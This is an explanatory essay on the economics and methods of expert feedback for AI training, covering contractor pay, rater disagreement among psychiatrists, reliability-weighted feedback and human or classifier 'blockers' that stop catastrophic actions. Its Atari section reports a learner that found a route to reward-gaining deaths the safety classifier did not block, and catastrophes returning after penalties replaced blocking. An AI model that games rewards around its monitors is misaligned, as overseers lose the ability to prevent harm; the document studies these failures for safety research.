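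Finding a model's mistakes also gets harder as the model improves. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Mercor's competitor Surge AI. He constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

A buyer can pay less by allowing less time, but the judgements may be worse. To meet the shorter limit, the retail specialist switched off her time tracker and asked two chatbots for help. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledges that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. A television writer in the Chinese report switched off his tracker so that he could finish his tasks unpaid without seeming slow. Recorded times can therefore understate how long a careful judgement takes.

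The formula also assumes that an expert can work through a queue of cases, but an expert who supervises a learner live must also be paid for the hours when nothing goes wrong.

### Pay for doctors and lawyers

Most published figures are advertised rates rather than what experts have earned. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)* offers physicians $115 to $150 an hour and requires board certification and a current licence. A broader Mercor listing for physicians, which the job board 4 Day Week reproduces, offers $110 to $250. A psychiatrist could get up to $350 for writing clinical scenarios and grading a model's answers, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

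For lawyers, 4 Day Week shows a Mercor listing at $100 to $150 an hour. LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) was a listing for senior attorneys with an American licence. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, the highest of these rates, according to an October 2026 Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarizes in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

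Mercor has given different figures for its average hourly rate. Its website listed $90 in November 2026, while Dagens PS found $111 on the company's page for experts and reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the average at around $125. All three figures come from the company, and they may cover different dates or groups of workers.

Whether the pay attracts doctors depends on what they could earn elsewhere. One physician told Fast Company that Mercor pays him about as much per hour as medicine does, according to Dagens PS. Radiologists may find the pay less attractive. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offered up to $120 an hour, whereas Expert Radiology, a remote practice, advertises $500 to $900 for clinical work, depending on speed and volume. Two advertisements don't establish a market price, but a gap that wide would put off many busy radiologists.

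### The market and the reported shortage

The market grew because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't check a legal memo that way, so AI companies pay professionals to define and judge good work. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that an analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimated the industry at $17 billion or more in early 2026. In November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). In a post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026), Foody claims gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, a figure that includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors.

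*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims that the company has a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But a New York Times story from August, which The Star carries as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reports the company's figures as 30,000 contractors sharing just over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Shared among five million people, the same money would come to 80 cents each. Most of the five million have presumably signed up but don't work on a typical day.

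Foody also told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, Dagens PS reports. He has a commercial reason to describe his product as scarce, and other evidence is mixed. According to Mercor's physician listing, an invitation to a project can take from a week to several months. The workers in the Chinese report describe hundreds of people rushing to claim tasks before they run out. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist recalls a client tripling a project's workforce while cutting the time allowed per task. Many of these workers were writers, so there could be a surplus of writers and a shortage of cardiologists. Bianet also reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, which suggests that many people want the work and any shortage is of those who pass its selection.

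### Dividing a $100 budget

With little money, a developer has to decide which questions to ask and which expert should answer each one. Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, built a system called PU-ADKA that makes both decisions together. The experts write answers, and a language model trains on them. The system looks for the set *S* of question–expert pairs that solves

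$$\max_{S}\;\mathcal{F}(\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(q,e)\in S}c(q,e)\le B$$

where $c(q,e)$ is the price of having expert *e* answer question *q*, *B* is the budget, and $\mathcal{F}(\theta_S)$ is the score on separate test questions of a model trained on the answers in *S*.

In the test with real people, the team consisted of one medical doctor, one senior doctoral researcher and three junior ones. Their prices followed typical salaries, in the ratio 5:2:1, so an answer cost 50 cents from the doctor, 20 from the senior researcher and 10 from a junior. The $100 budget would buy 200 answers from the doctor or 1,000 from the juniors.

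PU-ADKA first estimates which experts can answer which questions. It assumes that an expert can answer questions drawn from her own papers, and treats her ability to answer questions from other people's papers as unknown instead of counting those pairs as failures. A second component then chooses which experts to pay for which answers. Ten software agents each pick a question and an expert, and if several pick the same question, it goes to the expert with the best match while the other agents choose again. The agents learn from a shared reward, which is the improvement in the model's score, multiplied by a measure of how varied the questions are and divided by the cost of the answers. For equally varied questions, the doctor's answer has to improve the model five times as much as a junior researcher's to earn the same reward. The system also becomes less likely to choose an expert it has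 already used often, which spreads the work.

Wu and colleagues tested PU-ADKA on roughly 48,000 questions about sepsis and cancer, which GPT-4o had written from papers published in 2024. They kept only questions that Llama 2, the older model they were training, could not answer. In the main experiment, they used simulated experts based on the 20 authors with the most papers. They compared PU-ADKA with 18 baselines, which combined six ways of choosing questions with three ways of assigning them: at random, to the cheapest expert, or to the closest match. They used a second AI model to judge whether each of the trained model's answers captured the meaning of the reference answer.

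The table shows results for LESS, one of the six ways of choosing questions. LESS picks the questions likely to have the most influence on the model's performance.

| Method | Answers bought | Correct on test |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, random expert | 312 | 7.9% |
| LESS, cheapest expert | 1,000 | 12.1% |
| LESS, closest match | 508 | 12.1% |
| PU-ADKA | 632 | 18.2% |
| Every training question, no budget limit | about 38,600 | 22.1% |

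The cheapest experts supplied the most answers, but the closest matches did equally well with half as many. The best of the 18 baselines scored 14.2%. With the real team, PU-ADKA scored 15.2%, the best of four baselines 12.5%, and random choices 7.5%. PU-ADKA's advantage is smaller on a measure that controls for answer length. On that measure, it scored 25.6% in the simulation and the strongest baseline scored 23.5%.

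The $100 budget was notional, because the real experts answered during their ordinary paid hours and received nothing extra. The experiment priced a doctor's answer at 50 cents, which would pay for ten seconds of a physician's time at $180 an hour. A five-minute answer would cost $15, or thirty times as much. Raising every price in proportion would bring the budget to $3,000. The system could still make the same choices, because they depend on relative prices, and $3,000 is not much for 632 expert answers.

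The budget leaves out a bigger expense, the validation set. This is a set of questions with known answers, which the system needs to measure the model's improvement and calculate the reward. The dataset sets aside 4,722 questions for this purpose. GPT-4o could take their answers from published papers, but where nobody has published the answers, experts would have to write them, at a cost of about $71,000 at $15 each. The study needed no ethics review because the questions asked for facts from public literature and involved no personal data. Wu and colleagues give good evidence that matching questions to experts gets more out of a budget, but they did not test whether the method helps a learner choose a patient's treatment.

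### Opinions, permissions and outcomes

For some tasks, expert teaching is an ordinary expense for a developer who can hire thousands of doctors through one company. Gold's article describes Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who writes cases from her experience and grades the answers, including advice on whether a child with a cough should see a doctor. Medicine has reasonably settled standards for many such questions, and a qualified expert can apply them to a written case without putting anyone at risk. Recruiters now find these experts and check their licences.

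In its physician listing, Mercor asks doctors to write cases from their own practice, but promises that the work won't involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. A doctor can invent a plausible day of blood sugar readings for a surgical patient, but she will probably leave out the odd details that make real patients' charts difficult. In the TechCrunch article *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025), Foody explains that AI companies hire businesses' former employees because the businesses won't hand over their data. The developer gets less than the files contain, because former employees can share only what they remember and are free to tell.

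Some records are for sale. On its website, Mercor offers to help businesses sell data about their work, with software that masks more than 60 categories of sensitive identifiers. A hospital that sold patient charts this way would still have to comply with health-privacy law.

A developer who pays an expert still needs permission from the patient and the review board to try a dose. Developers can pay for simulations of some tasks. Foody says that Deeptune, a company Mercor acquired in 2026, has recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. A programmer can copy the rules that an accounting program follows, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how a patient will respond to insulin.

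More opinions also can't establish how an untried action would have turned out. Before the British ECMO trial, a developer could have paid every newborn specialist in the country to compare the two treatments and would have found the same disagreement that made the trial necessary. Mercor's *Disease-Area Clinician* offers $150 to $230 an hour to doctors who can interpret clinical trial results and judge whether they would change prescribing, but the doctors can start only after patients have taken the drug in a trial.

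## When qualified experts disagree

Having three physicians judge each item costs three times as much as having one, and the value of the extra opinions depends on why physicians disagree. Suppose three doctors read the same chart and recommend four, five and eight units of insulin. The third may have made a random error, such as misreading a number, and would choose a different dose if she saw the chart again. The difference may be one of competence, if she knows less than the others about patients who take steroids. Or it may be one of professional principle, if she reads the chart as they do and expects the same effects but accepts a slightly higher risk of dangerously low blood sugar in exchange for fewer infections.

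Random error shrinks when a developer averages more judgements, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. With *k* judgements, the variance of the error (its average squared size) falls to 1/*k* of its value for a single judgement. Differences in competence don't cancel, because if most doctors know too little about steroids, adding more of them brings the average closer to their shared mistake. With differences in principle, a larger panel gives a steadier average, but the doctors are as divided as before, and perhaps none of them would order the average dose.

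*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes four AI judges with a shared leaning: all were more lenient about medical answers than the stricter of the clinicians. When the researchers accepted any answer that at least two models approved, the pooled verdicts matched that clinician less well than the best single model did (0.30 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The comparison covered only 50 items, so the numbers are rough.

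### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The second term in the denominator is the variation due to some raters being harsher than others, and the third is the remaining variation, including random error. An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation reflects the items and 73% reflects the raters and their errors. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

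Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how much the raters disagree about the same item, and $D_e$ is how much disagreement would result from shuffling all the ratings at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data that score below 0.67. Alpha can also be negative, even when one rater is just harsher than another by a constant amount. If one doctor scores every insulin plan 4 and another scores every plan 2, their ratings of the same plan always differ, whereas two ratings picked after shuffling match about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, although the doctors never rank two plans in opposite orders.

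Several medical studies instead use kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement but applies to categories. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa compares several.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about what an AI system should tell someone with a mental health problem. They wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to psychosis, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

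Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities, using a written description of each score. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, then worked independently without knowing which model had written each reply. They produced 8,640 ratings.

The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A developer who wants something more dependable can average several raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the result. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* comparable raters has reliability

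$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad k=\frac{R_k\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R_k)}$$

For a target of 0.8 and a starting value of 0.295, *k* is (0.8 × 0.705) / (0.295 × 0.2) ≈ 9.6, which rounds up to 10 experts. For a starting value of 0.087, *k* is 42. The last column of the table lists *k* for each quality, calculated the same way.

| Quality rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Experts needed for 0.8 |
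|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 12 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 10 |

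At $15 for a five-minute judgement, a panel of 42 psychiatrists would cost $630 per item. A second panel of the same size would probably produce a similar average. That average would be close to the right answer if the psychiatrists disagreed because of random error, but if they disagreed on principle, it would only be a precise measure of the profession's average opinion.

Jafari and colleagues report that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. But their figures show marginally more disagreement over replies that might reinforce hallucinations, where ratings differed from the three-person mean by an average of 0.602 points on a five-point scale. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. The pattern looks stronger among the most disputed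 individual replies, where seven of the top ten, including the first six, concerned suicide or self-harm.

### What the interviews explain

After the psychiatrists rated the replies, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they did little good. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI system can't access.

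The experts disagreed most sharply about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply sets out the limits of what an AI system can do. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

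One psychiatrist rated the reply 4 and the other rated it 2. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer. Neither psychiatrist described the reply that way. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an averaged label can reflect a standard no clinician holds.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can hide disagreement. If half the experts always prefer one reply and half always prefer the other, the model learns that the two are equally good, although every expert thinks one is worse. If two-thirds of the experts prefer the first reply, the model scores it higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. A learner that only maximizes reward then chooses that reply every time, and the other experts' preference has no effect on what patients receive.

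Jafari and colleagues doubt that having the experts discuss until they agree would be better than averaging. They question whether discussion could uncover a correct answer, since, as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that someone would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that a longer calibration session might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

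The interviews make it plausible that the experts disagreed on principle, but they don't establish this for every quality. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4 on boundaries, so Expert C seems to have followed its wording more closely than Expert A. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how literally to read a rubric, which better wording could fix. The paper also misreads Expert C's average harm scores, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, as a sign that Expert C saw the most danger. In the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Expert C saw the least harm of the three experts, while giving the replies the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. Those scores may be coherent, but they don't fit the outlook the paper describes.

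### Three raters, isolated replies, one specialty

With only three raters, one unusual person can determine the result. On boundaries, Experts A and B gave similar average scores (3.82 and 3.54), and most of the disagreement comes from Expert C, who averaged 2.13. These scores don't show how many psychiatrists share Expert C's standard. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, call their result an existence proof and ask for replication.

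Agreement was also low in a larger panel, so the disagreement isn't peculiar to these three psychiatrists. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians made 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was, and the single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.31.

Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study could not measure random error. To do that, the researchers would have had to include some replies twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes this kind of check, asking people the same question at different times, in different words and with the options in a different order. Researchers can then estimate error from contradictions within one person's answers, and real disagreement from differences between people who each answer consistently.

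The study also collected scores, whereas reward models often learn from comparisons. If one psychiatrist consistently scores lower than another by the same amount, the ICC that Jafari and colleagues report counts this as disagreement, but such harshness has no effect on which of two replies a person prefers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend also calculating a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences, since a higher value on that version indicates systematic bias between raters. Without that figure, the study can't show how well the psychiatrists would have agreed on comparisons. For scores, *PEBS* (2026) describes a method that estimates how each rater uses the scale and adjusts for it, relying more on the group's pattern when a rater has given few scores.

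Isolated replies may also have made the task harder, because the psychiatrists had to imagine who was writing and what happened next. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on whole conversations about suicide risk. Six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, with three clinicians per conversation. Alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, though, the most common pair of ratings was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

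The two studies also differed in their clinicians. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which also developed the test and employed the researchers. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. They may have learned to apply the form accurately or adopted a shared company view, which is the conformity that worries Jafari and colleagues.

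Specific questions probably helped as well. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reanalyses ratings from an earlier study in which annotators answered five narrow questions about a reply, such as whether it named the danger and whether it invited the user to keep talking. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.733, even though the annotators had no long conversation for context. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, on whether the reply gave a specific contact for help.

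Low agreement among psychiatrists is not unusual in medicine. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found kappas of 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions, 0.38 for specialists reading brain-wave recordings, and 0.085 for clinicians identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. Kappa depends on the categories and the mix of cases, so these values can't be used to rank the specialties.

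Some medical disagreement is mild. Anaesthetists sort patients into risk classes before surgery. According to *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, they agree only moderately at best, but they tend to split between neighbouring classes. A learner can tolerate that more easily than a split between best practice and serious harm. All these figures come from medicine, so they don't show how often two housing lawyers would agree on a letter to a landlord.

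### Experts who know part of the task

A heart surgeon and an endocrinologist might both be qualified to comment on care after heart surgery, but the endocrinologist probably knows more about insulin and the surgeon more about bleeding. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, named the difficulty of learning from such people. They added a number β to the formula that turns rewards into a predicted choice:

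$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A,B)\,(R_A-R_B)}}$$

β measures how reliable the teacher is on this particular pair. For two plans worth 2 and 1, a teacher with a β of 3 picks the better one 95% of the time. A β of 1 gives the original formula's 73%, and with a β of 0 she is guessing. The expertise problem is to choose which teacher should answer which question when the learner doesn't know anyone's β.

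Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained learners to balance a pole and to make a simulated figure walk. The average walking score was 259 when a randomly chosen teacher answered each question and 890 when the most reliable teacher for that question did. The pole-balancing scores were 396 and 756, but results varied so much across the five runs that this comparison is weak. Some questions also suited no teacher, because they compared behaviour from two different regions. A question comparing an insulin plan with a plan for controlling bleeding would have the same problem.

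The experiment showed how much a learner could gain from knowing each teacher's strengths, but the researchers gave the system the true values of β, so it did not show how to discover them. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had already estimated reliability during training, but only as one overall figure per person. Their method multiplies the odds that each trainer is right. Suppose one trainer who is right 90% of the time approves an action, and three who are right 60% of the time reject it. The odds in favour are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 2.7, so the action is probably correct (73%) despite the three-to-one vote against it. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, the estimates converged on the true values. The game's score helped because the learner could check the trainers'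 feedback against outcomes.

Later work considered teachers' cost as well as their skill. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) introduced an algorithm for choosing which teacher to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, made the choice of when to ask a teacher part of the learner's planning. At each step, their system either acts or pays a teacher for a comparison, weighing the teacher's reliability against her cost. It did better than methods with a fixed period for asking questions.

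*REALM* (2026) estimates annotators' skill while a language model trains on their labels, without correct answers to check against. It ranked the simulated annotators correctly in every test. On questions with several options, it estimated a true reliability of 0.9 at between 0.81 and 0.99, but on a task with only two options, it estimated 0.28 for the same kind of annotator. This is a serious weakness for learning from comparisons, which usually offer two options.

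These methods all assume that a right answer exists and that reliable people tend to give it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave differences in values to other research. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also infers one true preference for each comparison, even though its examples of disagreement include controversial and subjective topics. Under that assumption, a doctor who consistently dissents on principle looks incompetent. A model that allows only positive values of β would estimate hers near zero and ignore her feedback. Yamagata and colleagues' method could even count her approval as evidence against an action, as it does for trainers who are usually wrong.

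### Keeping the disagreement

One way to avoid this mistake is to train a separate model for each expert. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes several recent reward models tailored to individuals or groups. If three physicians have each made the same 10,000 comparisons, training a separate model for each physician requires no more feedback than training one model on all their comparisons.

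Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow. Each consultant had graded how ill the patient was in each of 60 hourly snapshots, on a scale from A to E, and their agreement was only fair (Fleiss' kappa 0.383). The researchers tested all eleven models on 2,600 records from another hospital's database, in which half the patients left intensive care alive within the hour and half died there.

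They also measured how well each model could reproduce its own consultant's grades, which they called learnability. An expert who consistently applies a simple rule scores well even if nobody else shares it, though one whose reasoning is too complicated for the model may score badly. Two consultants with highly learnable grades still produced models that hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.27. One consultant had put 3% of the snapshots in the middle grade and the other 37%. Random error is unlikely to explain such consistent differences.

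A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and one trained on the vote of the consultants whose grades were easiest for a model to learn scored 0.438. The improvement suggests that developers should check experts for consistency before pooling their judgments. Neither model performed well, and the test was somewhat unfair. The consultants had only graded how ill each patient was, but the test counted a grade of A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death.

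Training separate models for experts who disagree still requires someone to choose which model to use for a patient. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin. The developer of a crisis line, for example, could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits the service. That seems workable for a system with one purpose and an accountable owner. It seems harder for a general chatbot, because the developer can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

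Jafari and colleagues also propose keeping the full spread of ratings and asking a person to step in where experts disagree. A hospital could do this for insulin by leaving the dose to the doctor whenever the panel had disagreed about similar charts. A chatbot company would find this much harder. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, and experts are likely to disagree about these conversations.

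Asking narrower questions costs less, and the evidence for it is fairly encouraging. Experts A and C could presumably agree on whether a reply included a disclosure that it came from an AI, even though they disagree about whether the disclosure was required. Somebody still has to settle that disagreement. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the developers of the form had already decided which omissions had a high potential for harm, and the clinicians mostly had to spot them, so their agreement doesn't show that other clinicians would have classified the omissions the same way.

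For insulin, a developer could ask doctors how likely each plan is to push blood sugar below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and let the hospital decide how much of that risk to accept. Later readings can show how accurate the doctors' forecasts were for the plans that patients received, but the hospital can't use them to determine how many dangerous lows are worth one fewer infection.

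## Stopping the learner before it does harm

Doctors who disagree over whether to give four or five units of insulin would probably all refuse to give forty. An expert can therefore stop the worst doses without settling how much risk is acceptable. In this kind of intervention, a person checks every action the learner proposes and replaces the unacceptable ones before they take effect. The aim is to prevent catastrophes, which are irreversible and so unacceptable even once during training.

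*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mechanism with a small grid that contains a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the learner tries to step into a pit, the person blocks the move. The learner stays where it is but receives a penalty at least as bad as the lava, so it becomes less likely to try that move again. On a ward, if the learner proposed forty units, the doctor would give the patient four and the learner would receive the penalty for forty.

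A programmer could leave the person out and give the learner a reward of −200 whenever it falls in. Reinforcement learning normally handles mistakes this way, but the learner has to fall in at least once to receive the penalty. With insulin, a patient would have to receive the forty units before the learner was penalized.

The supervisor doesn't need to know the best action. Let $Q_H(s,a)$ be her estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*, and suppose it is never wrong by more than β. She blocks every action for which

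$$Q_H(s,a)<\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-2\beta$$

She never blocks the best action, because at worst she rates it β too low and a rival β too high, and her tolerance of 2β covers both errors. Any action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best, since her tolerance accounts for 2β and the two errors for β each. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the learner's whole future return, but their proof covers only a single choice. Losses can add up over successive choices, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the total could reach 40β. A doctor who knows roughly the right dose can therefore rule out any single terrible dose, but she might still allow a long run of slightly bad ones.

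### Handing the supervision to a classifier

Nobody can watch a learner through millions of actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could supervise for a few hours and then hand the job to software. They had an untrained learner play an Atari game, slowed down so that a person could keep up. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame and blocked catastrophic moves, while the system recorded each situation, each proposed move and whether the researcher had blocked it.

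The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, which they called the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little, because an unnecessary block only slows learning, whereas a missed one allows a catastrophe. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers had to declare certain events catastrophic.

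| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate |

Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. It still became good at Pong and Space Invaders when supervised. The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had never supervised, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

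Road Runner was harder because a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, though, the learner learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's recorded decisions and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20 but didn't eliminate them.

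That failure is a serious problem for any automated supervisor. The learner tries many actions and keeps those that score well, so if a harmful action scores well and the Blocker doesn't block it, the learner will tend to find it.

Saunders and colleagues also compared blocking with punishment. A person first blocked every catastrophe, as before. The blocking then ended, and the learner received a penalty for each catastrophe it caused. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain from a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

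In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving the penalty and eventually tries to enter the zone again. The researchers checked this by counting how often a learner under supervision attempted the forbidden move. It made 0.012 attempts per game while it was still learning and 0.003 once they switched learning off. When they also made it always choose its most probable move, the attempts stopped. A system therefore needs a supervisor for as long as it keeps learning, even if it has behaved well for months.

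### What the supervision costs

The time a person spends supervising is the time per judgement, *t*, multiplied by the number of observations. That number depends on how many catastrophes the classifier needs to see, *n*, and on how many observations go by for each one the learner attempts, ρ. The total is

$$T=t\times\rho\times n$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and 120 examples of such attempts were enough. The person therefore spent about 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

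The learner produced examples quickly because it was incompetent. After about 200,000 frames, it had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted catastrophes that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. So the safer the learner is at the start, the longer it takes to collect examples of catastrophes. This is a problem for constrained tasks, because no hospital would start with an incompetent learner.

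For insulin, suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor needs one minute to check a dose, that the learner proposes a catastrophic dose once in 1,000 times, and that 120 examples are again enough. Collecting them would take 120,000 hourly doses, or the first day after surgery for 5,000 patients. The doctor would need 2,000 hours to check the doses, which would cost $360,000 at $180 an hour. If the learner proposed catastrophic doses a tenth as often, the study would need 50,000 patients. Even 120 examples is probably too few, because a dangerous dose for one patient may be right for another, whereas the forbidden zone in Pong is always in the same place.

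Doses that doctors reject are much more common than this, at about one in ten in Wang and colleagues' trial. But doctors presumably rejected most of those because they thought they could choose a better dose, so a classifier trained on these rejections would learn the doctors' preferences more than which doses kill patients.

One way to reduce supervision time is to make danger more frequent. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their simulated learners right next to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that they wouldn't learn to avoid it too soon. The person needed only about a tenth of a second per judgement, and supervision took three to five hours per task. The method is sensible in a simulator, but with patients it would mean deliberately bringing people close to a dangerous low and withholding the penalty for it from the learner.

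Asking the person to watch only in unfamiliar situations also reduces the number of observations, but this is safe only if the system never misses a new kind of danger.

### Catastrophes that start several steps earlier

Saunders and colleagues call all three Atari catastrophes locally avoidable, meaning that a different move at the last moment prevents them. The supervisor therefore needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. To prevent the loss, a supervisor has to recognize that mistake before anything looks wrong.

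Xu and colleagues tried to solve this by adding a world model, a simulator that the system learns from recorded experience. Before each action, the system simulates what the learner would do over up to ten steps. A classifier trained to imitate human judgements checks each simulated state. If the classifier rates any state as too dangerous, a planning program replaces the action the learner was about to take.

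They tested this on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One puck could stop at once, but the other had to start braking several steps in advance. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method protected only the first puck, while looking ahead brought catastrophes close to zero for both.

The person only had to label the obstacle as dangerous, and the world model identified which earlier actions led there. This improves on the 2017 method because the supervisor no longer has to foresee the consequences. But the world model has to be accurate, and somebody has to know how far ahead to look. Xu and colleagues also collected their first 100,000 steps with random actions, the kind of exploration that a constrained task rules out.

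### Drivers who take the wheel

Driving suits human intervention because a licensed driver can usually see danger coming and knows what to do about it. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person sat at a steering wheel while a learner called HACO drove a simulated car. The person pressed a paddle to take over and then drove until the danger had passed. Training raised the estimated value of whatever the person did during a takeover and lowered the value of what HACO had proposed. HACO received no score for its driving.

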